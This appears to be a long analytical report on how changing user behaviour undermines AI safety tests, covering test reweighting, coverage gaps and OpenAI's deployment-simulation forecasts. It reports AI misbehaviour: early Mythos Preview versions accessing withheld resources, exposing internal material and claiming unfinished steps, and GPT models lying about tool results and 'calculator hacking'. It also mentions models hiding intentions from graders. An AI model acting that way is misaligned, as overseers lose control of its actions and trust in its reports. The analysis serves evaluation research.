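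Even a correct split doesn't identify the cause. The five points may come from people who signed up because the new model could do their work, or from an advertising campaign aimed at engineers. The one point may be due to the model or to another few months of practice.

### What later cohorts add

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is more recent and covers agents. The estimated price of the average task rose 27%. It also rose within individual kinds of work, by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. People were bringing more valuable tasks of the same kind, so a shift toward more expensive kinds of work can't explain the whole rise.

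They may not have been the same people, though. The sample covers about 235,000 users with an average of 1.7 sessions each, too few to follow most of them over seven months. Management, sales and law were the fastest-growing occupations in the sample outside software, so the mix of users was clearly changing.

People who know their subject delegate more. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. A typical prompt led Claude to take about five actions in a novice's session and about 12 in an expert's. Some of this gap arises because experts bring different tasks. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% before matching. An influx of experts could therefore lengthen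 the model's unsupervised work even if the model stayed the same.

Researchers usually use account age to test for familiarity. In the March 2026 Economic Index, Massenkoff and colleagues at Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. Each extra year since sign-up was also associated with prompts that took almost one more year of schooling to understand.

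A slope like that could mean that people learn to bring harder problems, but it could equally mean that early adopters had harder problems to begin with, or that people who got little from Claude had already left. Anthropic raises both alternatives. It also found that longer-standing users' success rate was about 5 points higher, and about 3 points higher when it compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks. Choosing easier tasks therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, but the comparison still leaves out people who stopped using Claude.

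Users don't always delegate more as they gain experience. In the March data, people who had used Claude longer worked back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a job with a bare instruction. In Claude Code, however, experienced users turn on auto-approval more often.

New users can also make the average request easier, even when the model improves. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the schooling needed to understand a typical Claude.ai prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. The February sample coincided with the release of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, but more casual users were signing up and coding was moving to other products. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

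OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) avoids some of these difficulties because it covers the company's own researchers. Advertising and seasonal sign-ups are poor explanations for a change among employees. The paper reports that the researchers gave agents increasingly complex tasks over the year and that the agents succeeded more often. But the researchers were also gaining practice, their tools were improving, and their employer had announced a goal of automating research work, so they had other reasons to delegate more.

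### Growth in capability and growth in delegation

If capability were the main cause, we might expect delegated work to grow about as fast as what models can do. METR measures what a model can do by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

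Measures of delegation have grown at very different speeds. The table converts each to a doubling time, assuming a constant rate of growth.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Trend as of November 2026 | | 3.6 months |
| Longest turns in Claude Code (99.9th percentile) | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 | about 1.8 times | about 4 months |
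| Median turn in Claude Code | Several months to early 2026 | almost none | |
| Estimated price of the average Claude Code task | October 2025 to April 2026 | 1.27 times | about 17 months |
| Agent hours per employee hour at Anthropic | March to August 2026 | at least 6 times | about 2 months or less |

Only the longest turns kept pace with the horizon, and one three-month match could be a coincidence. Agent hours grew faster because people can run many agents at once without any single task getting longer. At METR's current pace, a horizon roughly triples in six months, while the price of the average task rose by only about a quarter. The units differ, so the ratio has no exact meaning, but an analyst can't forecast the usage mix by assuming that all of it follows the capability trend.

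### Deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between how much autonomy a model can handle and how much it exercises. Its evidence includes the comparison of METR's tests with Claude Code's turn lengths, as well as data on how its own staff use Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released a new model in that period, so the change may not come entirely from ability that had gone unused.

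The size of the overhang is quite uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that METR tests models with nobody interrupting and no real consequences. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the length of the horizons, on which the overhang depends, was much less stable. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

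Models also do worse on real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to METR's 50% success standard, but on tasks far shorter than 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Estimates of METR's horizon, projected from the models' benchmark scores, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the horizon in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

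These comparisons are rough. Some delegated tasks may be impossible or badly specified, and Naam compares real work with projections rather than with METR's own measurements. But the comparisons suggest that much of the apparent overhang is not unused ability. Someone who gives an agent two-hour jobs instead of 20-hour ones may have judged correctly what it can do.

Any remaining gap matters for safety figures because people can close it without a new model. Suppose hard tasks could usefully make up 25% of a model's use but currently make up only 10%, and people close a tenth of the remaining gap each month. After six months, hard tasks make up 25 − 15 × 0.9⁶, or about 17% of use. With the new model's failure rates from the first section's example, 0.5 per 10,000 routine requests and 20 per 10,000 hard ones, the overall rate rises by more than half, from 2.45 to about 3.8 per 10,000, even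 though the model hasn't changed.

This would still be capability-driven drift, but with a delay. A company that pauses its releases should therefore keep measuring use. An analyst who looks for the effect only in the week of a launch will miss most of it.

### How strong the causal case is

There is fairly good evidence that capability contributes to usage drift, but poor evidence on how much. People can't usefully give a model much work that it is unable to do, users explored again when they moved to GPT-4, and the value of Claude Code tasks rose within the same kinds of work. But none of these studies separates the effect of a better model from that of whatever else changed at the same time, and the best study of individuals suggests that most of the drift in how people used an older chatbot came from new users.

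Because people choose their models, comparing users of an old model with users of a new one doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Anthropic found that among paying Claude.ai users, Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, handled 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that the matching human work pays, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points among these users and 2.8 among API customers. Users of the stronger model would therefore have harder tasks even if its release had led nobody to attempt anything new.

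A staggered rollout solves this problem because customers don't choose which model they get. Suppose a company gives a new model to a random half of its customers in March and to the rest in May. By the end of April, hard tasks have risen from 10% to 14% of use in the first group and from 10% to 12% in the second. Season, advertising and growing familiarity affect both groups, so the best estimate of the new model's effect is the difference, 2 percentage points. Prices, permissions and interface can't explain the difference either if the company keeps them the same for both groups.

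The design could exaggerate the effect if customers who know that a better model is coming save their hardest jobs for May. It could understate the effect if two months is too short for people to change how closely they supervise the model. It also misses everyone who signs up because of the new model, since it tests only existing customers. Giving new customers either model at random would show whether the model shapes their first habits, but not how many people the release attracted. To measure that, the company would have to launch the model in some regions before others, and publicity could still reach the regions that were waiting.

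We don't need to know why use changed to correct a current safety figure. If hard tasks are now 16% of use, the old weights are wrong whether the new users came for the model or for a discount. The cause matters for predicting the next figure. In the earlier example, hard tasks rose from 10% to 16% of use, and extending that trend in a straight line gives 22% for the next period. But five of those six points came from new users. If existing users add another point and nobody new arrives, the share will be 17%. If new users also supply half of the traffic again, and 21% of their use is hard tasks, it will be 19%. The 17% forecast makes sense if the last group of new users responded to a promotion that has ended, and the 19% forecast makes sense if the next model is likely to attract as many people again.

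## Checking whether a fixed safety test still matches real use

The overall failure rate on a fixed safety evaluation depends on the mix of tasks its builders chose. To check whether that mix still resembles real use, an analyst sorts the test items and a recent sample of traffic into the same categories and compares each category's share of the two sets. The analyst then reweights the test results to match current usage and lists the kinds of request that no test item covers.

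### Comparing a test with recent traffic

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, made this comparison for a test of coding ability. They had one language model sort about 14,000 messages from real sessions in JetBrains programming tools, and the tasks in a test called SWE-Bench Pro, into the same 16 kinds of request. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the test but only about 45% of messages in the longer real sessions. In the other messages, people asked the agent for things such as explaining code, planning a change, reviewing work or running commands.

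The same classifier has to label both the test and the real traffic, as in a comparison of two periods. Slinko and colleagues had no human labels to check their classifier against, and three models agreed on only 76.1% of labels. That much disagreement could easily produce a gap of five points, but probably not one of 49. The traffic also has to come from the right product. When they applied the classifier to three public collections of coding sessions, the mix of labels was visibly different in each.

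A mismatch doesn't always make a test's result wrong. Slinko and colleagues also split 700 of the test's tasks into several steps, which is closer to how people work. The agents' costs roughly doubled, but the share of tasks they solved didn't change consistently. Slinko and colleagues ran each version only three times, so they could have missed a small effect. The analyst has to reweight the results to find out whether a mismatch affects a failure rate.

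### Reweighting the results

In an invented example, a safety test has 900 short prompts and 100 long agent tasks, but long tasks now make up 40% of real use.

| | Items | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of use | Weight per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Long agent tasks | 100 | 6 | 6% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| All items | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 100% | 100% | |

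A category's weight is its share of use divided by its share of the test. This is the importance weight from the first section, with the test in place of the old traffic. The three failures on short prompts count as 3 × 0.67 = 2, and the six on long tasks count as 6 × 4 = 24. The total is 26 failures per 1,000 requests, or 2.6%, nearly three times the test's unweighted rate of 0.9%.

The new figure is also less certain. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance in a sample, is:

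**Standard error = square root of the sum over categories of (share of use² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of items)**

This gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.3 points for the original 0.9% rate. Nearly all of that error comes from the 100 long tasks, which had six failures. The exact 95% confidence interval for the long-task failure rate is 2.2% to 12.6%, so the overall rate could plausibly be between about 1.1% and 5.2%.

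The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of items. If every result has the same variance v, a plain average of n results has variance v ÷ n. A weighted average has variance v × (sum of squared weights) ÷ (sum of weights)². Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

**Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)**

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,000 (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²). The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² ÷ 2,000 = 500, half the number of items. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which compares how well language models judge their own accuracy, uses half the number of items as a warning threshold. Across its 120 comparisons, the median effective sample size was 90% of the number of items, and the lowest was 14%.

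Even 500 is too high, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both categories. Results on long tasks vary more, and they carry the larger weights. A random sample of only about 280 real requests would give the same standard error as the reweighted test.

Adding more short prompts would hardly reduce the standard error. For a fixed number of items, the standard error is smallest when the builder allocates items to each type in proportion to its share of use × √(rate × (1 − rate)). With 1,000 items, about 730 long tasks and 270 short prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. Long tasks usually cost much more to run, so a developer with a fixed budget might choose fewer of them.

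Test builders often write many items from one template, which further reduces the information a test provides. The standard correction, given in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If the 100 long tasks were ten variants each of ten templates, with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 53 independent tasks. The standard error of the 2.6% would rise to about 1.3 percentage points.

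The failure rate and the usage mix must also use the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so this is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response from what Anthropic published.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, weighted real test results by how common each kind of request is in WildChat, the public collection of conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 15.2% of a test's prompts about sexual content and 2.2% of those about self-harm, a sevenfold gap. Sexual content was also about 119 times as common in WildChat. By their formula, requests that the model fails to refuse should therefore be about 800 times as frequent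 for sexual content as for self-harm. (Two of the products they print don't follow from the formula, so this ratio uses their refusal rates and prevalences.)

That ratio is rough because the test contains prompts that a model ought to refuse, while WildChat's sexual content may include a good deal of acceptable fiction. It also doesn't account for severity, even though one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many explicit stories.

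### Requests that no test item covers

Reweighting fails for a kind of request that the test leaves out, just as it does for one missing from past traffic. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) formally requires that every kind of request that occurs in real use also occur in the test if scores are to be weighted to match that use. Kaur gives an extreme example in which a model fails only on one kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The test results may then include no failures, even though the model fails nearly all the time in real use.

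An analyst can still put bounds on the overall rate. Let q be the share of use that the test doesn't cover, r the reweighted failure rate on the rest, and u the unknown failure rate on the untested part. Then:

**Overall rate = (1 − q) × r + q × u**

Since the rate u in the untested share q lies between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between (1 − q)r and (1 − q)r + q. Suppose 10% of use now consists of jobs lasting several days, which the test doesn't include, and the 2.6% rate applies to the other 90%. The overall rate is then between 2.3% and 12.3%, before allowing for sampling error. The range is always q wide, however many items the tested categories contain. To show that the overall rate is below 3%, the developer would need to test categories covering all but about 0.4% of use.

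Testing even a few items from the missing category helps a great deal. If the model completed 50 independent multi-day jobs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on u would fall from 100% to about 5.8%, and the upper bound on the overall rate would fall from 12.3% to 2.9%. Adding thousands of short prompts instead would lower the overall bound by less.

An analyst can also narrow the bounds by assuming, for example, that multi-day jobs fail at least as often as long agent tasks. Then u is at least 6%, and the lower bound rises to 2.9%. This assumption is plausible but untested, so a developer who relies on it should publish the wider range too.

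Published results should list the requests a test doesn't cover. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched public tests to 41 kinds of work activity and found that the tests covered only 24. It keeps the other 17 in its classification so readers can see the gaps. Many of those 17 are physical activities, such as operating vehicles, which few people would ask a language model to do. The number of uncovered categories therefore matters less than how much of real use they account for and how much harm a failure in them could do.

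Such lists are uncommon in safety testing. Of the 210 safety tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 34% came with a statement of which risks they leave out, and 81% covered only known risks that their builders had defined in advance.

A list can also miss categories that nobody thought to define. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that human and automated testers who work within a predefined set of harms cannot find the harms left out of it. In a current open-weight model, non-English prompts brought out harms that English tests missed. Gaikwad recommends bringing in evaluators who work in settings different from the developer's. A developer can also read a sample of the requests its classifier labels "other", since new kinds of request may appear there first.

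### What a 24-hour test of Mythos Preview missed

Anthropic's internal release of Mythos Preview shows how serious such a gap can be. The company expected the model to be unusually capable, so for the first time it held an early version back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours of testing. A small group ran about a dozen checks in parallel. In an automated audit, another model played out invented scenarios with Mythos Preview. Other checks tested for deliberate underperformance, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal sensitive data. The group also replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents.

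The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. It did find some problems, such as the model's tendency to claim steps it had not completed. But the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, when early versions took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks. For example, they gained access to resources that staff had deliberately withheld, and exposed internal material outside the company.

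Anthropic concluded that it had not tested the model hard enough in long agent sessions, the setting that worried it most. Very long sessions are hard for the auditing model to fake, probably because it has to invent every file, error message and tool result and keep them consistent for hours. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so testers need a large number of these sessions to see one. Limiting access to a small group made the test safer but reduced the variety of work, and the 24-hour deadline led people to focus on blatant failures.

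Replaying real prompts did not close the gap. Staff had written those prompts for earlier models, so they probably included few of the jobs people would give only to a more capable one. In the bounds, q began to grow as soon as staff started using the new model.

Rarity alone would have made the behaviour hard to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one session in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's full audit of each model has 2,300 sessions, and an audit of that size would miss the behaviour 79% of the time even if its sessions perfectly matched real use. The actual odds of catching it may be better because the audit's scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour.

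Anthropic has since extended the audit so that the auditing model can give the model under test real tools on isolated computers, copies of the company's code, and real user sessions as starting points. The company still describes it as challenging to test in such settings outside real deployment.

Other tests of agents also have problems with realism. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 tests of agent safety and found that they mostly use sandboxed, constrained settings, and that the realism of the setting affects how safe a model appears.

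### How quickly prompts drift

A test that matches real use when it is new can go out of date. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, estimated how quickly prompts change. They took the opening prompts of about 479,000 English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and compared them across time periods, regions and groups of users. They grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.

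The main measure, MAUVE, compares two samples of prompts. It represents each prompt as a point, with similar prompts close together, then groups the points and compares how common each group is in the two samples. A score near 1 means the samples are alike, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96. Samples from different times averaged 0.54, and the score fell as the gap in time grew. Samples from different user groups averaged 0.61, and samples from different regions averaged 0.05.

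To measure how this drift affects performance, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small open models on conversations from one period or user group and tested them on prompts from another. They trained a second copy of each model on data that included the target period or group, and GPT-4o judged which copy answered each prompt better. When the period changed, the copy trained on older data lost 44% of comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. When the user group changed, the copy trained on a different group lost 87% and won 2%.

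The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of comparisons lost, averaged over the three kinds of drift, not a fall in accuracy. For drift over time, the older model lost only seven percentage points more often than it won.

The measured drift also doesn't predict the size of the loss. Prompts differed slightly more between periods than between user groups, but the losses between user groups were far larger. One reason may be that in the comparisons over time, both copies learned partly from the same older months. The 87 to 2 result is surprisingly lopsided for two copies of the same base model, so it needs replication. The study also measured how well models followed instructions, not how often they did something unsafe.

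The evidence that users' prompts change is stronger than the evidence that these changes make models less reliable. The prompts sent to one free chatbot changed measurably within about a year, before people could delegate much work to agents. A developer should therefore compare its safety test with recent traffic at least once a year, and probably at every major release.

MAUVE can also reveal a mismatch within a category, which comparing category shares would miss. An analyst can score a category's test items against real requests in the same category, and then score two random halves of those requests against each other. If the first score is much lower, the test items differ from the real requests even though they share a category. Kaur found such a difference using a simpler measure of similarity. Prompts from two public tests of harmful requests were more than three times as similar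 to each other as to real chatbot queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the tests may still resemble what attackers send.

### The case for keeping a fixed test

A developer could replace its whole test with a fresh sample of traffic at every release, but it could no longer compare models. If the failure rate rose, the cause could be either the model or the new tasks.

Giving two models the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an old model fails 30 of 1,000 tasks and a new one fails 20, 18 of which the old one also failed. The failure rate has fallen by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.37 points. If each model had faced its own random set of 1,000 tasks, the standard error would have been about 0.70 points, and each model would have needed about 3.5 times as many tasks to match the shared test's precision.

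Fixed tests can also include many more rare and severe cases than a random sample of ordinary traffic would. If a dangerous kind of request makes up 0.1% of use, a random sample of 1,000 requests will contain about one, while a test builder can write 200. This makes the overall result unrepresentative, but it gives a usable failure rate for the category, which an analyst can weight by the category's share of real use.

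Kaur shows that well-chosen hard cases can be very efficient. Suppose an expert's testing campaign has a 90% chance of finding a failure in a dangerous model and a 10% chance in an acceptable one. One campaign without a failure then provides as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean results on a test where a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000. The campaign percentages are illustrative, and measuring them would require models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

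Test builders also know the right answers to their own tasks. They can check in advance that a task is possible, decide what counts as a failure and write a program to detect it. With a request from real traffic, someone has to work out afterwards what the model should have done. Because of this, Slinko and colleagues kept SWE-Bench Pro's tasks and automatic checks, and changed only how the simulated user presents the work. They found no clear way to check answers to planning or code-review requests automatically, so copying the mix of requests in real use would have added many items that nobody could score reliably.

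However, a fixed test shows only which model fails less often on that test's mix of tasks. When Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety tests, they found no evidence that the tests ranked the models consistently. Others can adjust the results to their own mix of uses only if the developer publishes failure rates and item counts for each category.

### A frozen core and a refreshed part

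The usual compromise is to keep part of the test frozen and refresh the rest from recent use so that it matches the current mix of requests. The frozen part holds the rare, severe cases and the tasks with well-checked answers, and the developer uses it to compare models over several years. Keeping this part private is better, since a model trained on the answers may pass without being any safer.

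Several recent papers recommend similar approaches. Slinko and colleagues suggest a static core matched to measured use, plus smaller parts in which a simulated user responds to the agent's actions. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) tested ways of shrinking a test using logs from Microsoft, and recommends a small, regularly refreshed set of tasks that covers every category. Choosing tasks this way reduced predictive accuracy only slightly, but a selection based on little recent history worked poorly after a long gap. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety tests and argue that tests need to be part of deployment, not just modelled on it. With so few interviews, the study is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

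At each refresh, the developer should also run the previous model on the new items, to separate changes in the model from changes in the items' difficulty. Suppose the old model failed 2.0% of last year's refreshed items and fails 3.0% of this year's, while the new model fails 2.4% of this year's. The new items are harder by 1.0 percentage point, and the new model is better than the old one by 0.6 points. Without the extra run, the developer would see only the rise from 2.0% to 2.4% and could wrongly conclude that the new model is worse.

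It is better to refresh a safety test when use has changed than on a fixed schedule. A developer could set triggers for this, such as the effective sample size falling below half the number of test items, or an untested category reaching 1% of use. The usage threshold should be much lower for high-stakes requests, because a small share of use can account for most of the expected harm.

Tests built from recent traffic, including OpenAI's replays of real conversations, are limited because that traffic still reflects what people asked the previous model to do. For jobs that only the new model can do, the developer has to guess what people will try and write test tasks before release. Early users can then supply real examples, if the developer limits access and monitors their use closely.

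Some gaps between the test and real use will remain whatever the developer adds, because a test has to be safe to run. A tester can give a model a fake bank account or a copy of a company's servers, but not the power to do serious damage if it fails. In real high-stakes work, the model often needs that power to be useful. Test results carry over only if the model behaves the same way when the consequences are real, and it may not if it recognises the test.

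Even a small share of work that can't be tested realistically can matter, especially when its effects can't be undone. In Anthropic's February study, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If a developer could not test those calls realistically, and the model failed on 0.1% of the rest, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% of calls.

The developer can reduce that uncertainty by extending the test or by restricting how people use the model. Anthropic urged the outside partners who received Mythos Preview not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. To the extent that they complied, the untested share of use stayed small. Anthropic would have to monitor their use to know whether they complied.

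## Predicting a new model's failure rates from earlier conversations

A developer can predict how often a new model will misbehave by having it respond to real earlier conversations instead of specially written test prompts. OpenAI calls its version "deployment simulation." The conversations already reflect recent use, so the developer doesn't have to reweight the results. The prediction will still be wrong if people ask the new model for different things, and OpenAI's tests of the method give the most direct published measurement of that error.

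### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
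3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the graders, which are instructions that tell another model how to recognise each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags is the predicted rate.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and reports how far off the predictions were.

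Keeping the graders fixed prevents a change of grader from looking like a change in the model's behaviour. But the forecast and the later check then miss the same kinds of failure. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate of lying is twice the forecast. Several graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to read or learn to hide their intentions.

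The method generates only the next reply, so it doesn't show how the user would respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. A single turn can still include hundreds of tool calls when the model is working as a coding agent.

Earlier conversations can't be used to predict the rates of very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that rare would occur once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, and 37% of such samples would not contain it.

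### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

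The simulation was compared with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the prediction for the new model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In those nine categories, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of such cases.

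Thirteen cases is a small sample, but in all five cases where only one method was right, it was the simulation. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about 3% of the time. Three of the five cases were about extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. This is a common weakness of fixed tests once models can pass them.

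The simulation also predicted the rates themselves fairly well. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. A selection of those rates shows where each method did well:

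| Flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this much less often than GPT-5.2. Instead, GPT-5.4 did it about three times as often, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would roughly triple.

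Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues had chosen a score that measures how improbable a forecast makes the observed result, with lower scores being better:

**Score = −[real rate × ln(predicted rate) + (1 − real rate) × ln(1 − predicted rate)]**

This score gives common behaviours much more influence than rare ones. The simulation's score, summed over the 20 categories, was worse by 0.00065. The fabricated facts category alone made it worse by 0.00100, while the category for lying about tools improved it by 0.00097. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few categories and is weak evidence either way. The simulation came closer to the real rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that had changed less.

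When a category's failure rate has changed little, the simulation's errors can exceed the change, so last year's rate may be a better guess. But nobody knows before release which categories will change.

The order of events also weakens the result. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation, both in the figures for the simpler methods. The results above use the April forecasts and the corrected figures.

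The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either simpler method (p = 0.64 against no change and p = 0.13 against the challenging prompts). With the April forecasts and corrected figures, the p-value against the challenging prompts is 0.047, but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

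The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running it then. But it was fairly common, so this test is little evidence that the audit would find something rarer. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit detects any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

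### How much of the error came from older conversations

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people ask GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the replay conditions. Any difference between replaying GPT-5.4's conversations and replaying GPT-5.2's comes from the conversations. The two errors multiply:

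**Predicted rate ÷ real rate = (replay of new conversations ÷ real rate) × (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations)**

The largest errors came mainly from the replay conditions. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the replay conditions must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between how they generated replies for the study and for the live product, and they have since fixed that difference.

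This is the best evidence that usage drift has a limited effect on safety figures. Three months of real change in what people asked, and the release of a better model, changed no category's failure rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The typical effect was probably smaller, since 2.5 is the largest of 20 values and includes chance variation in rare categories. The effect of rising capability could be smaller again, because the comparison includes drift from every cause.

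However, the study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with a file attached, which left out the people whose use is most likely to change with a better model. The remaining conversations were mostly ordinary chat, and the models were closely related. Failure rates in ordinary chat may also differ much less between categories than they do in the first section's example, where drift multiplied the overall rate by 3.6.

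Other results in the same study show that failure rates can change considerably without a new model. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though the reverse was true for the quarter of categories with the largest changes. Changes in use could explain the weekly variation, but OpenAI also updated its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model, during the same period. Williams and colleagues had sampled GPT-5.2's conversations over about seven weeks, and they suggest that using only the most recent ones might have reduced the error.

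They also warn that past conversations may not match how people will use a more capable model, and that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do or are allowed to do. OpenAI's blog post adds that users may adapt to a model's new abilities.

A month after that post, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described such a change. It reports that during limited internal use, a model trained for very long tasks failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Replaying shorter conversations would be a poor way to find such failures, because a model that works for longer has more chances to take an unwanted action.

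### Public conversations as a substitute

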